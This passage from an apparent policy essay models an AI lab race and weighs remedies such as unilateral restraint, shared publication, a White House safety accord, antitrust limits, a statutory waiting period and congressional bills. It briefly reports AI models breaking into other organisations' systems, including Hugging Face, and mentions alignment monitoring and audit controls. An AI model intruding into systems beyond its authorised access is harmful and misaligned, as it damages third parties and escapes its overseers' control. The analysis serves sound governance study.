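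N × (N − 2)

times the rest of a lab's business, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with five, more than 15 times. A small gesture of restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded industry.

In Gan's main case, with three labs, the prize is worth exactly three times the rest of a lab's business, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals. Greater restraint does slow them down, though not by much:

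| Share of computing power for capability research | Rivals' share if only one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if only one lab holds back | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Even if that lab almost stopped its research, the danger would be higher than if all three labs kept to 10 percent. OpenAI's pause in August fits this pattern because Anthropic did not join it, but two weeks was probably too short to change anyone's chances of winning.

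### Fewer labs, a public lab or no secrets

Governments could also change who takes part in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation sometimes makes people better off. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A single lab would have no rivals to beat and would bear all of the industry's losses, so it would choose the same pace as the common rule sets.

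These results depend on how the model treats danger. Gan's main case divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each new lab brings its own danger instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated. Polborn (2025), who also worked on the 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. If so, a merger that leaves two labs could make the labs more reckless. A merger that leaves one would end the race but give a single company control of a very powerful technology.

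Limits on computing power, another common proposal, could backfire in a market with few firms, where extra resources can make AGI safer according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Dziuda therefore suggests restricting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources to work on safety as well as new capabilities. This policy would be hard to defend in public because it would subsidise an oligopoly.

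The same group sees merit in a government-sponsored developer that puts safety ahead of speed, because it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. But it would probably have to be a serious contender to influence the leaders. In Gan's contest, a lab that is far behind has almost no chance of the prize, so the leaders would race much as they would without it. Competing seriously would take a great deal of money and computing power, and political pressure to overtake the leaders could erode the public developer's caution.

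Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Publication would remove both causes of the race. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up every other lab, so each would face the full danger its own work created. Capability research would become a public good, and companies tend to invest too little in public goods. Economists usually regret this, but here the lower investment makes people safer.

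Gan describes this as an ideal that real releases would not match. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start during the delay, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry again. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also covers only misalignment, but publication would help criminals as well as competitors. A rule requiring labs to disclose what their models can do, but not how to build them, would avoid much of this danger, though labs would still race.

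### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control and audit:

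1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

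The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary for now, although its text includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

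In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. It can reduce the danger if the audits lead labs to do more safety work, but even a fivefold increase in every lab's safety share would leave the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this result, since each lab would still choose its own speed.

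The accord might do more to reduce carelessness, which Gan's model leaves out. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. A board committee that heard directly from auditors might have acted on such warnings. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so customers will find it no easier to recognise a careful developer. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did will also learn little about whether they have.

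### Competition law

A voluntary agreement on speed would face a legal obstacle, because US antitrust law may treat an agreement between competitors to delay better products as a restriction of output, much like a cartel's. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution, even when groundless, may deter useful cooperation. Such cooperation could include testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to one another, sharing alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a test result crossed a threshold.

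Until 2024, US regulators had joint guidelines in which they recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. That year Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to clarify this, and suggests using existing laws on joint research and information sharing as models.

Existing law may already allow some of this cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to certain joint research ventures and standard-setting bodies, meaning a court weighs the cooperation's benefits against its harm to competition before ruling it illegal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation needs an exemption at all.

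In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership.

Economists have good reason to be suspicious of an exemption, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development can easily move on to prices or customers. In Gan's model, coordinated labs maximise their joint profit, as a cartel would, and they reduce the danger only because a catastrophe would destroy that profit. Gan would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but says the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. A limit on research also affects customers differently from an ordinary cartel. In the model, labs shift computing power from research to customers, who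 get more use of current AI models but wait longer for better ones.

Most of the measures on Felstead's list don't require developers to agree on how fast to move. Sharing accident reports doesn't look much like a cartel, and it could proceed if regulators gave clear guidance. A joint pause carries the most legal risk, but it would also do the most to slow the race. If Congress set the limit itself, developers would only have to obey it and wouldn't need an agreement or an exemption.

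### A speed limit in law

In his November essay, Amodei asks for such a law. It would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing, and allow evaluators inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this speed limit the most novel idea in the essay. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

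The waiting period would apply to every developer, so none would fall behind its rivals by obeying it. If the labs trained four such models during the takeoff period, waits of 90 days would add about a year. In Gan's model, the best rule that applies to all labs and delays them by no more than a year reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Amodei's rule would probably achieve less, because it restricts only one use of a new model and researchers could keep using the older ones.

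Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related worry about Amodei's September proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself.

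The models partly support this suspicion. If every lab slows down equally, whichever is ahead stays ahead. The cost of audits and evaluators is also a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one. But when a race leaves both the companies and the public worse off, a rule can benefit both. The charge of capture fits a rule that mainly keeps new companies out much better than one that mainly slows the leaders. Amodei's waiting period would apply to Anthropic's own best models. A regulator that did not depend on the industry for its information could meet part of Karpf's objection.

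Congress had three major proposals before it on 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and stop dangerous ones, and all would leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in which failures they address:

| Proposal | Main differences | Failure it addresses |
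|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly hidden quality |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Hidden quality and harm to others |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Hidden quality, harm to others and the race |

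The liability in the SAFE AI Act would cover accidents like the intrusion into Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer. The draft is also the only one of the three with an explicit power over the speed of development. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and racing labs in Gan's model get through the whole takeoff period in that time. The draft has one Republican backer so far. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto a bill.

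### Rivals abroad

An American law would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. They may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting similar ones.

A foreign rival limits how long a domestic rule can hold developers back. If the United States could delay its labs by only a year before a rival caught up, the best common rule in Gan's model would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent if the labs could take as long as they needed. Even the 47 percent figure assumes that the rival adds no danger of its own. To get closer to 6 percent, the United States would need the other country to accept a limit too, and each government would need a way to check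 that the other was complying.
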